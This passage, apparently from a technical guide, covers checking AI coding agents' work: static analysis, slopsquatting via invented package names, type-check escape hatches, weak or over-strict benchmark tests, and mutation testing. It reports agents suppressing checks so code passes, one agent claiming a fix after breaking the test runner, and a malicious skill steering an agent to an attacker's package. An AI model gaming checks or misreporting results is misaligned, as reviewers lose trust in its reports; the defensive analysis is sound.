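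Strict rules can also reject a lot of good code. A practitioner's blog post on the Coimbra study, also titled *Unreliable in Practice?*, recommends a rule in Clippy, the Rust linter, that flags direct access to a list by position. Such access caused many of the crashes in the study, but it is safe where the code has already checked the list's length. An agent that has to clear hundreds of harmless warnings may start suppressing them all.

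*CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses an agent to classify each warning as true or false, then fix the code behind the true warnings and suppress the false ones. This saves reviewers time, but if the agent misclassifies a true warning as false, it hides a real fault.

A security analyser follows the possible paths through a program. It may trace text from a web form into a database command, or find a path on which the code uses a null pointer. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the Clang static analyser on model-written changes to eight open-source C projects. GPT-4o and two smaller models each attempted 212 small bug fixes and features, with one try per task. Depending on the model, 2 to 32 of the changes did not compile. In the code that did, the analyser reported 9 to 18 uses of a possibly null pointer and 9 to 72 unsafe conversions between types.

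In one task, all three models failed to fix a bug in which the program used memory in an error message after releasing it. An analyser can find this kind of bug if it recognises the project's own function for releasing memory, but it can't detect code that shows customers other people's orders unless someone has given it a rule about permissions.

Security analysis also has to be repeated after every revision, because a clean result for one version may not hold for later ones. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites experiments in which vulnerabilities became more common as a language model repeatedly tried to improve the code, unless outside checks constrained the process.

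### Packages that do not exist

Agents sometimes import packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails and the agent notices. But anyone with an email address can upload a package to PyPI or npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript, so an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and register malicious code under them. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that if an agent installs such a package, the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment and steal data from it.

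Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so an attacker could reach users of several providers by registering one of these names. The models could not look names up in a package registry, and an agent that can may do better.

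Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, roughly 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

To check whether a package existed, Churilov queried each registry in two independent ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov counted a name as absent only if every query failed to find it, and treated a timeout or server error as unknown. One round could be enough for an automatic gate, but the gate should hold back unknown names.

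Such a gate must also account for packages whose name differs from the name in the import statement. For instance, `import yaml` in Python loads the PyYAML package. In Churilov's earlier list of names that all five models invented, 26 were actually from correct import statements of this kind.

A registry lookup succeeds even when an attacker has registered an invented name, so it can't confirm that the package is the intended one. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes a more direct attack, in which a malicious skill steers an agent towards a package the attacker chose. The safest check is therefore a list of packages the team has already approved, with exact versions. For anything new, a person can look at the package's age, publisher and source code. They can also search for similar names, since 54 of the 104 names that all five models invented were a single-character edit away from a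 real package.

### Escape hatches

Programmers can override type checkers and linters. In the order function, the agent could have silenced the error without handling the missing customer, for example by writing `customer!.orders`. The exclamation mark makes the type checker assume a value is present. The function would then pass the check but crash the first time it looked up an unknown customer.

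TypeScript has several other escape hatches:

- The type `any` permits every operation on a value. Results derived from that value often have the type `any` too, so the gap spreads to other code.
- The comment `@ts-ignore` hides all type errors on the next line. `@ts-expect-error` does the same, but causes an error itself once there is nothing left to hide.
- A comment starting with `eslint-disable` turns off rules of ESLint, a common linter, for a line or a whole file.
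- A configuration setting can turn off a check for the entire project.

*Mid-Harness* (2026) gives an example of the last kind. A test suite failed with a TypeScript error, and the agent was not allowed to edit the test files. It considered two settings meant to make the test runner ignore that error code. A second model, acting as judge, gave 9 points to the setting that would work and 3 to the other. Ignoring the error may have been reasonable given the restriction, but the setting also hides any later errors with that error code.

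Agents cannot always avoid suppressing type errors. Pohle (2026), in *AgenticTyper*, had agents add type checking to two old JavaScript codebases with 81,000 lines in total. The type checker initially reported 633 errors. The agents could add type annotations but could not change what the programs did, and an automatic comparison after each edit enforced this. If fixing an error required a change in behaviour, they had to suppress it with `@ts-expect-error` and a comment.

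The agents added an average of 409 suppressions per run over three runs. Pohle classed 383 as necessary, either because the error was a real bug that needed human review or because the type system could not describe working code. The other 26 were avoidable, in some cases because an agent had suppressed an error everywhere a value was used instead of once at its source. Pohle counts all 633 errors as resolved, but the bugs behind some of the suppressions are still in the code. The test also used only the most lenient of three planned checking levels. The strictest would add the null checks that detected the missing customer.

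Agents add escape hatches in ordinary projects too. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed changes that await review) by agents with 269 by people. All of them changed types in TypeScript projects. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, and people 0.24 times. Agents also used more exclamation marks and type assertions, which make the checker accept a type it could not confirm. These counts are per pull request rather than per line, so larger changes by agents could explain part of the gap. GitHub Copilot was an exception and removed `any` more often than it added it.

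In the same study, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' pull requests that received a decision, compared with 91% of the human ones. Across all pull requests, agents had the higher acceptance rate, 45.8% against 25.3%, but this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers overlook the problem. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the human ones, so most of the human pull requests were neither accepted nor rejected.

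### Failing the build when the count rises

A ban on escape hatches would have blocked AgenticTyper's 383 necessary suppressions. A more practical rule is to count the existing ones and reject any change that increases the total. A project that starts with 409 could run this script before each merge:

```bash
pattern='@ts-ignore|@ts-expect-error|@ts-nocheck|eslint-disable|: any\b|as any\b'
count=$(grep -rEo "$pattern" src | wc -l)
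[ "$count" -le 409 ] || exit 1
```

The script searches the source folder for common types of check suppression and fails if it finds more than 409. When someone removes ten, the team lowers the limit to 399 so that the count can't rise again. If a new suppression is necessary, a person raises the limit and records the reason.

A text search like this misses `Array<any>` and `customer!`, and it counts matches inside comments. Linter rules that forbid `any` and non-null assertions like `customer!` are more accurate because they work on parsed code. A single total also lets an agent remove a harmless suppression and add a dangerous one without changing the count. Separate counts for each file make this harder. Configuration files need their own review, since one changed setting can disable a check everywhere without adding to the count. The agent must not be able to change the limit, because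 it might raise it to pass the check.

### Should agents work in strictly typed languages?

The main argument for strict types is that they expose errors while the agent can still fix them. GitHub also points out that developers now depend on more code they did not write, and that types show how its parts fit together. Declared types also help when later tasks reuse code, because if an agent changes a function's return type, the type checker can flag every caller that still expects the old type.

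*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) offers some evidence from a company codebase that contained both TypeScript and Python. When the company switched from Anthropic's Opus to a locally run GLM model, the share of commits (saved changes) that were fixes rose from 48.4% to 86.8% in Python and from 41.7% to 63.3% in TypeScript. The paper attributes the smaller rise in TypeScript to its compiler, which caught some of the weaker model's errors before they reached the repository. But this is one codebase with only 48 TypeScript commits before the switch, and the work in the two languages may have differed in other ways.

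The argument against strict languages is that they are harder for models to write. In the Coimbra study, 23,416 Rust programs failed to compile, compared with 6,996 Java programs for the same problems. Repairs also take time. In the *Generative Compilation* experiments, generation took almost four times as long on average with feedback after each finished output, and less than three times as long with feedback during generation. A strict language may not be worth it for a script that someone will run once and delete.

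A failed compilation does little harm because it is visible and happens before anyone relies on the code. Strict types therefore suit code that other tasks will build on, provided that the agent can run the compiler and the project limits ways to bypass type checks. The evidence is too limited to justify rewriting a working Python project in another language. Python has optional type annotations and type checkers, so a team can start with the functions that agents reuse most.

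## What a passing test run shows

Running the tests can catch faults that static checks miss, such as the wrong sort order in the customer example. But a pass covers only the cases in the tests, and a test that never started provides no evidence that the code works.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

The two-line `mean` function from earlier crashes on an empty list. Suppose a user reports this and asks for 0 instead, and an agent writes this fix:

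```python
def mean(values: list[float]) -> float:
    try:
        return sum(values) / len(values)
    except Exception:
        return 0.0
```

Two kinds of test check the change. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and should pass on the new code. Here, it checks that `mean([])` returns 0. A pass-to-pass test, such as one that checks that `mean([2, 4])` returns 3, already passes and should keep passing. It catches regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work.

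| Old code | New code | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | The change fixed the case in the test |
| Pass | Pass | That case still works |
| Pass | Fail | The change broke that case, or the test is out of date |
| Fail | Fail | The fault is still there |
| Either | Test did not run | Unknown |

The fix above passes both tests, but neither test covers a missing value. The function now returns 0 after any error, so a missing value produces a believable average where the old version would have crashed and drawn attention to the bad data.

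SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, uses the same two kinds of test. Its tasks are resolved issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the benchmark applies an agent's patch to the old code and runs both sets of tests. The agent sees the issue and the repository but not the tests, and its patch must pass all of them. Most of the measurements below use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-screened tasks that OpenAI presented in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

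### When the tests never start

A test runner is the program that finds and starts the tests. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) records a result as unknown if the runner stops with an error before it reaches the test. The study covers 118 repair attempts by two small open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, on 31 tasks. In two of the tasks, an agent's edit stopped the runner.

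The first task was in Django, a Python web framework. Devstral edited the function `call_command` to use a name it hadn't imported. The test runner calls that function at start-up, so it crashed before either of the two requested test suites began. Devstral still reported that it had fixed the issue. Qwen also kept the runner from starting in three attempts at this task, but didn't claim success.

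To find out whether the tests with unknown results would have passed or failed, Gao ran the original function during start-up and switched to the agent's version for the tests. In all four attempts, both tests ran and failed. With an artificial fault that affected only the start-up, the result was a pass, so an unknown result is compatible with either outcome.

The second task was in pytest, a test runner written in Python. While working on the requested fix, Qwen deleted the return value of a neighbouring function that pytest uses when it starts. All four final tests came back unknown. When Gao restored the return value and kept the rest of the edit, three tests passed and the one for the requested fix failed.

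A linter would probably have caught Devstral's missing import before any test run, but static checks can't help when the fault is in the script that launches the tests. Gao examined a helper script from the Superpowers project that starts tests through npm, the JavaScript package manager. If npm was missing, the script could finish with the message "all tests clean" without starting any tests.

An agent's summary of a test run can also be wrong even when the results are clear. In one of Gao's conditions, a Qwen3 model extracted the facts from test records correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In a later trial, all 122 verdicts the models delivered were right, but 16 responses misstated facts and 11 others claimed more than the records supported. A gate should read the test runner's results instead of the agent's summary.

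### A test that passed for the wrong reason

Programs often collect output in a buffer before sending it on, and flushing the buffer sends it immediately. Django's commands print through a wrapper around the real output stream. In another of Gao's tasks, calling `flush()` on the wrapper did not flush the stream underneath, and the agent had to fix that. The project's test did roughly this, with a stand-in object that recorded any flush of the underlying stream:

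```python
out.write("Working...")
out.flush()
out.write("OK")
assert underlying_flush.called
```

Qwen left `flush()` unchanged and changed `write()` so that every write also flushed the stream. The first line of the test therefore triggered a flush, the second did nothing, and the third triggered another flush. The test passed because its assertion checks only that a flush happened at some point. The patch also passed every additional official test Gao had selected.

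Gao traced where the flushes came from. With Qwen's patch, both came from writes. With the official fix and Devstral's repair, one came from the explicit call. A small change to the test exposes the difference:

```python
out.write("Working...")
underlying_flush.reset_mock()
out.flush()
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The second line erases the record of earlier flushes, so only the explicit call can satisfy the assertion. Qwen's patch failed this version, while the official fix and Devstral's repair passed. Qwen's patch also broke output objects that can write but have no flush method. These had worked before, but with the patch, every write to them raised an exception.

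Watching the test fail on the old code would not have revealed the problem, because the original test did fail there and then passed with both Qwen's bad patch and Devstral's good one. The test was also weaker than it looked. With the official fix, it still passed after Gao removed its explicit `flush()` call, probably because Python closes and flushes such a stream when it destroys the wrapper. Gao could make the assertion fail by writing directly to the stream without the explicit call and keeping the wrapper alive.

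This is one patch by a small model, so it doesn't show how common such passes are. Studies that strengthen a benchmark's tests give a better idea.

### How many accepted patches are wrong

Researchers have doubted SWE-bench's tests almost since its release in 2023. Fawcett (2026) summarises the early work in *Rebuild Dossier*. SWE-bench+ (2024) examined successful patches by a GPT-4 agent and judged 31.1% suspicious because the tests were too weak. In another 32.7%, the issue or its comments had given away the solution. Without these two groups, the agent's success rate fell from 12.5% to 4.0%. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write additional tests, which exposed 345 wrongly accepted patches.

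Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched harder in *SWE-ABS*. They gave GPT-5 the issue, the existing tests and the reference fix, which is the patch the project merged. The model wrote more tests, then added others for relevant lines that no test had run. Next, it wrote wrong fixes that passed the original tests. If a wrong fix also passed the new tests, the model used it to write further tests to reject it.

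One of these wrong fixes concerned an astronomy file format that marks missing values with "NO" in any capitalization. The fix accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". The project's tests covered only the first two spellings.

SWE-ABS then retested 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. UTBoost's tests had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so the measured share of wrong patches depends heavily on how thorough the tests are.

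The method's first batch of new tests caught a bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding tests built from wrong fixes raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the result that the fault affects, so high coverage (the share of lines that the tests run) is weak evidence of correctness.

Two of the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by their main error:

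| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 47% | A button should have required permission to add records; the patch required permission to add and to change them |
| Incomplete fix | 35% | Objects of a subclass turned into the parent class; the patch corrected only some of the places where this happened |
| Wrong type | 7% | A database password went to another program as a number instead of text |
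| Mishandled boundary | 6% | A tool that prints code turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python |
| Off by one | 1% | A patch missed the entry it should have removed from a list because it looked one place too far along |
| Other | 4% | |

These shares come from the paper. Yu and colleagues gave different ones in their slides for the ICML conference: 46% wrong logic, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% wrong types and 12% boundary errors, including off-by-one errors. In both versions, wrong logic and incomplete fixes make up at least three quarters of the errors, and type checkers catch few of either kind.

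Some of the rejections are debatable. The twenty-five password patches failed because a new test supplied a number as the password, and the original tests had used only text. This is a bug only if users can configure a numeric password.

The researchers also found 53 tasks in which their new tests required incidental details of the reference fix. One reference fix happened to shorten a printed value to 42 characters, so a test required that length. The researchers corrected these tests before counting rejected patches. Excluding all 53 tasks gives a more cautious estimate of 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. The researchers call 53 out of 500 their false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is a share of tasks, not the share of valid patches that the tests would reject.

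*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a higher figure. For each patch that had passed, an auditor tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the reference fix would pass, and succeeded for 26.8% of the patches. Here too, a patch counts as wrong if a test can detect any difference from the reference, even in behaviour the issue never mentioned. When agents first wrote a specification in structured English, the audit lowered their score by 27.0 points on average, compared with 0.1 points with a formal specification.

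Together, these results suggest that roughly 15% to 25% of the agent patches that pass the tests of well-maintained projects are incorrect. The figures may be lower for newer models. A team can't use SWE-ABS to decide whether to accept new work, because it needs a correct fix to compare with.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project, also reject code that works. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 pull requests by agents for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an agent had written a patch, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the tests.

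Because reviewers can be inconsistent, METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent patches that pass the tests.

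The reviewers chose among three main reasons for a rejection:

- The patch did not solve the problem or had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- Its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

Better tests could catch the first two but not the third, so the gap doesn't measure how many patches are wrong. The mix of reasons also changed between models. Claude 4 Opus had barely more patches merged than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Poor quality matters for reuse even when the code works, because later tasks involve reading and extending it.

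METR lists several limits. The agents had one attempt and couldn't revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors normally can. The reviewers had no automated tests or linters to consult, although METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems.

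### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for a code-diagramming tool to read Python's type annotations. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed with an import error.

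In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. One task described a single bug in the function `nthroot_mod`, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

METR's study suggests that false rejects are much rarer. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The main reason is probably that OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have bad tests. But even if every other task were sound, the flawed 59.4% of OpenAI's 138 tasks would amount to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that between 5% and 10% of tasks were flawed.

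Overly strict tests can also produce misleading passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. A pass on such a test shows that the model was trained on the project's history, which wouldn't be the case for a team's private code.

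OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later reviewed it too. The blog post *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) dates this review to July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher examined the flagged tasks more closely and judged 200 of them broken, while engineers in a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

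The second review found some tests that were too weak and others that were too strict. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers chose weak tests as the problem most often, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

Strict tests do less harm in a team's own repository, where the agent can usually read them and a developer can correct them. They still waste time, and they may lead an agent to copy an irrelevant detail or to edit or delete the test.

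### Getting more out of a test run

An exit code is not enough to confirm that a test ran. If pytest crashes while starting, it can return the same code as for an ordinary failure, and a faulty launch script may report success. It is safer to look for the test's name in the results. The script below does this for the empty-list test, assuming that the agent has committed its change on a branch and the old code is on `main`:

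```bash
t=tests/test_stats.py::test_mean_of_empty_list
git restore --source=main src     # old code, new test
pytest -rfp "$t" > before.txt
git restore src                   # the agent's change
pytest -rfp "$t" > after.txt
grep -q "^FAILED $t" before.txt && grep -q "^PASSED $t" after.txt && pytest
```

The last line runs the whole suite only if the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code. If the test file can't load, often because it imports a function that doesn't exist yet, pytest reports an error instead of a failure, and the script stops. Someone should also read the failure message in `before.txt` to check that the test failed because of the reported bug, a division by zero, and not for an unrelated reason such as a misspelled variable in the test.

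Two of Gao's cases show why it matters to run the whole test suite. In a pytest task, both models changed how a helper looks up recorded warnings so that it accepted only an exact match of the warning's type, and a request for any kind of warning no longer found a more specific one. The patch passed the two tests that the agents could see but failed other tests already in the project. In a Django task, Qwen fixed one sort order and broke another. All six final checks passed, but the project's existing tests for the second sort order failed.

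The existing tests can't catch a fault they don't cover, so a change also needs new tests for the request's edge cases. For `mean`, these include a list with one value and a list with a missing value. The rejected patches in SWE-ABS suggest others: an empty tuple, mixed capitals, a number where the code expects text, and an instance of a subclass. If the request is about an action, as with the flush, the test should clear earlier events and check immediately after the action.

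Tests can also miss faults that occur only the first time a component is used. Gao tested a version of the zstd compression library that was not supposed to request memory while decoding. It requested four bytes the first time it decoded an empty input and none after warming up, so a test that began with a warm-up would have missed the fault.

New test cases should check only what the request asks for. In one task, Yu and colleagues replaced a test for the exact wording of an error message with one that checked for the essential words and the relevant column names. A correct fix with different phrasing could then pass.

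## Judging tests that the agent wrote

Agents often write tests along with their code. These tests are weak evidence that the code is right, because an agent that misunderstood the task will probably repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

The hospital agent, for example, counted patients by date of admission instead of date of prescription. It might write a test with a patient who entered hospital in December and received the drug in January, and set the year of admission as the expected result. The query would count the patient in that year, so the test would pass.

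### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with five models on short Python tasks. They selected model-written programs with faults that were hard to expose. A model then wrote tests either with the faulty program earlier in the conversation as its own answer, or in a new conversation with only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

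Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to verify its tests did not close the gap. Both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the lines on average, so coverage doesn't explain the difference. The models were fairly small and the faults were difficult by design, so the gap matters more than the rates themselves.

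Some tools keep only the tests that pass on the current code. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, warns that this can discard tests that expose a defect.

### Tests from a fresh start

An agent's tests can be weak even when its code is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services from written specifications, five times each. All 15 programs were correct. Sion and April also ran the agent's tests against 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault. The tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests that the same model wrote in a new conversation, first from the specification and then with the code, detected 95.4%.

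One specification required the key for recognising repeated payment requests to belong to the user, not to the login session. The agent implemented this correctly but wrote no test for it. A later change could therefore break it while every test still passed, and a user who logged in again and retried a payment might pay twice.

Tests written by GPT-5.5, a model from another provider, detected only 85.1%. This suggests that starting a fresh conversation matters more than switching models, but Sion and April compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task.

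Only 0.7% of the extra tests checked for the wrong behavior, but a gate that required every test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. That count excludes tests that failed only because of a bug in the experiment's own test runner.

Models make more mistakes when writing tests for harder specifications. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from the specification alone. Depending on the model, only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the correct human-written program, and 13% to 84% rejected a wrong one. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted the correct program most often but rejected the fewest wrong ones. A model that works from the specification alone can't copy errors from the code, but it can still misread the specification.

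### SWEPatchTest

An agent's tests can therefore fail in two ways, by accepting wrong code or by rejecting correct code. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure on 619 tasks from three benchmarks of real software projects. For each task, an agent wrote tests for a reported issue. The researchers then ran these tests on the faulty code, the reference fix and patches from earlier attempts by coding agents. Across all tasks, 27,749 of these patches were correct and 54,830 were wrong, or about 45 and 89 per task. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's official tests.

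For task i, let g_i be 1 if the agent's tests fail on the faulty code and pass with the reference fix, and 0 otherwise. Let w_i be the share of wrong patches that the tests reject, and c_i the share of correct patches that they accept. With N = 619, the four rates are:

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Recognition Rate (GRR) | (1/N) Σ g_i | How often the tests reproduce the issue and accept the reference fix |
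| Wrong Patch Detection Rate (WDR) | (1/N) Σ w_i | Average share of wrong patches rejected |
| Correct Patch Acceptance Rate (CAR) | (1/N) Σ c_i | Average share of correct patches accepted |
| Joint Validation Rate (JVR) | (1/N) Σ [g_i = w_i = c_i = 1] | Share of tasks on which the tests get everything right |

The bracket in the last formula is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A run without a clear result, such as one that times out, earns no credit for accepting or rejecting the patch.

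| Model | GRR | WDR | CAR | JVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 49.60% | 84.69% | 61.68% | 5.17% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. An agent that relied on them would often rework code that was already right. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of wrong patches (WDR) and accepting 76.47% of correct ones (CAR), but its JVR was only 5.49%. The top three models' JVRs are too close to rank them.

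The JVR is a harsh measure because one wrong verdict among about 133 patches fails a task. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which models consistently reproduced the issue. The 9.21% therefore doesn't measure how often an agent can write sound tests for everyday tasks. A team with only a few patches to judge learns more from the WDR and CAR.

One task came from Caddy, a web server. Its `default_bind` option sets the addresses on which the server listens, but the server failed to start if the option listed more than one. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the faulty code and passed with the reference fix, as it should. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and it accepted a patch that those tests reject. The test also expected an error when the option was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a correct patch. Across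 the whole task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

The issue didn't mention the order of the addresses either, so the official tests may be too strict here, as some SWE-bench tests are. The invented error is a clearer mistake. A developer could find it by checking which sentence of the request each assertion comes from.

### Mutation testing

A team rarely has dozens of correct and wrong patches for the same task. Mutation testing needs only the code and its tests:

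1. Run the tests on the unchanged code and set aside any that fail.
2. Copy the code and break one small thing on purpose, for example by changing `>=` to `>`. The broken copy is a mutant.
3. Rerun the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived.
4. Repeat this with other breaks and count the killed mutants.

The result is the mutation score:

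mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test can kill it. Swapping the two sides of an `or` often produces one.

Suppose a shop charges 4.99 for shipping, except for members and for orders of at least 50:

```python
def shipping(total: float, member: bool) -> float:
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0.0
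    return 4.99
```

The agent writes two tests, which together run every line:

```python
assert shipping(80, False) == 0.0
assert shipping(20, False) == 4.99
```

| Mutant | `shipping(80, False)` | `shipping(20, False)` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50` | 0.0 | 4.99 | Survives |
| `and` instead of `or` | 4.99 | 4.99 | Killed |
| `return 5.99` instead of `return 4.99` | 0.0 | 5.99 | Killed |
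| `member or` removed | 0.0 | 4.99 | Survives |

None of the four mutants is equivalent, so the score is 2/4, or 50%. Adding tests that `shipping(50, False)` and `shipping(20, True)` both return 0.0 kills the two surviving mutants and raises the score to 100%.

A perfect score doesn't show that the code is correct. If the shop had meant orders above 50, the first mutant would be the correct program, and it would fail the new test. Mutation testing shows whether the tests detect a change in behaviour, but someone has to compare the expected values with the request.

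### What to do about a surviving mutant

An agent can use the list of surviving mutants to improve its tests. *MuMuTestUp* (2026) describes a system that marks each mutant in the source code as killed, surviving or never reached by a test. The system treats a surviving mutant as a sign that the assertions are too weak. In the shipping example, though, the assertions were fine, and the tests needed new inputs.

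Other studies suggest that missing inputs are common. Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain (2026), in *Covered Is Not Checked*, examined eleven open-source Java projects. Wherever the tests made the program choose between two branches, the researchers forced it to take the branch it had not chosen. No test failed for 18% of the branch outcomes that the tests covered. Of the 22 such cases they looked at closely, half needed a new input to expose the change, and in about a third the change made no difference to the program's results.

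In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) asked someone who had not designed any of a suite's test inputs to propose ten mutants. The suite's twelve checks killed five of them. After the researchers added kinds of inputs that the suite had lacked, the same checks killed the other five.

### How many breaks agents' tests notice

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to whole programs. Six agents each received detailed specifications for 165 open-source command-line programs and wrote a test suite for each program without seeing any code. For each program, the researchers had made an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement.

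Claude Opus 5's tests killed 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's killed 50.1%, while the other four agents stayed below 40%. Most of the tests were valid, since 96.1% of Opus's passed on the correct program. The agents were much better at building the software than at testing it. When they wrote programs from the same specifications, Opus's programs passed 91.8% of the reference tests and Astra's passed 92.7%.

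Many suites were too small and left out combinations of inputs. For example, the search command of ast-grep, a code search tool, accepts several files at once, and one mutant ignored the second file. Opus tested the command with two files and killed this mutant, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one. In another case, Opus's assertion was too weak. Its test requested a command-completion script for the Elvish shell but checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands, so a mutant that returned a Zsh script survived.

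Sol's score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1% when it could consult the working program. The combined tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash killed 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Opus's tests alone. Tests from different models may therefore miss many of the same faults.

These scores probably understate how many ordinary bugs the tests would catch, because the mutants were deliberately narrow. In 73% of cases, exactly one test in the reference suite could kill the mutant. But the agents also had unusually good specifications. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

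*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used a cruder mutant that removes all of a function's behavior. One task was to test `handle_mail_rule`, which processes emails in the document manager paperless-ngx. The mutant replaced the function's entire body with `return 0`.

GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which all the emails had already been seen, so the function had nothing to do. The test checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to change the mailbox and left both messages in place. A function that does nothing would also pass these checks, and the test passed on the mutant. The reference tests used cases with visible effects, such as a rule that deletes two of three messages, and they failed on the mutant immediately.

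In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents mostly test what a function should do and rarely what it must not do or what should stay unchanged. Stronger models wrote fewer, more precise tests, whereas larger suites tended to score higher in *TestSuiteBench*. The results probably differ because agents write tests for one particular behaviour in *SWE Atlas* and for an entire program in *TestSuiteBench*.

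### Tests that replace the code they should exercise

Tests often use a mock, a stand-in for something slow or unpredictable such as a database or a payment service. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test can also replace the part it should exercise:

```python
def test_checkout(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(shop, "shipping", lambda total, member: 0.0)
    assert shop.checkout(total=50, member=False) == 50
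```

The second line replaces the shipping function with one that always returns 0. The test can still check how `checkout` adds up the bill, but it would pass with any of the four shipping mutants above.

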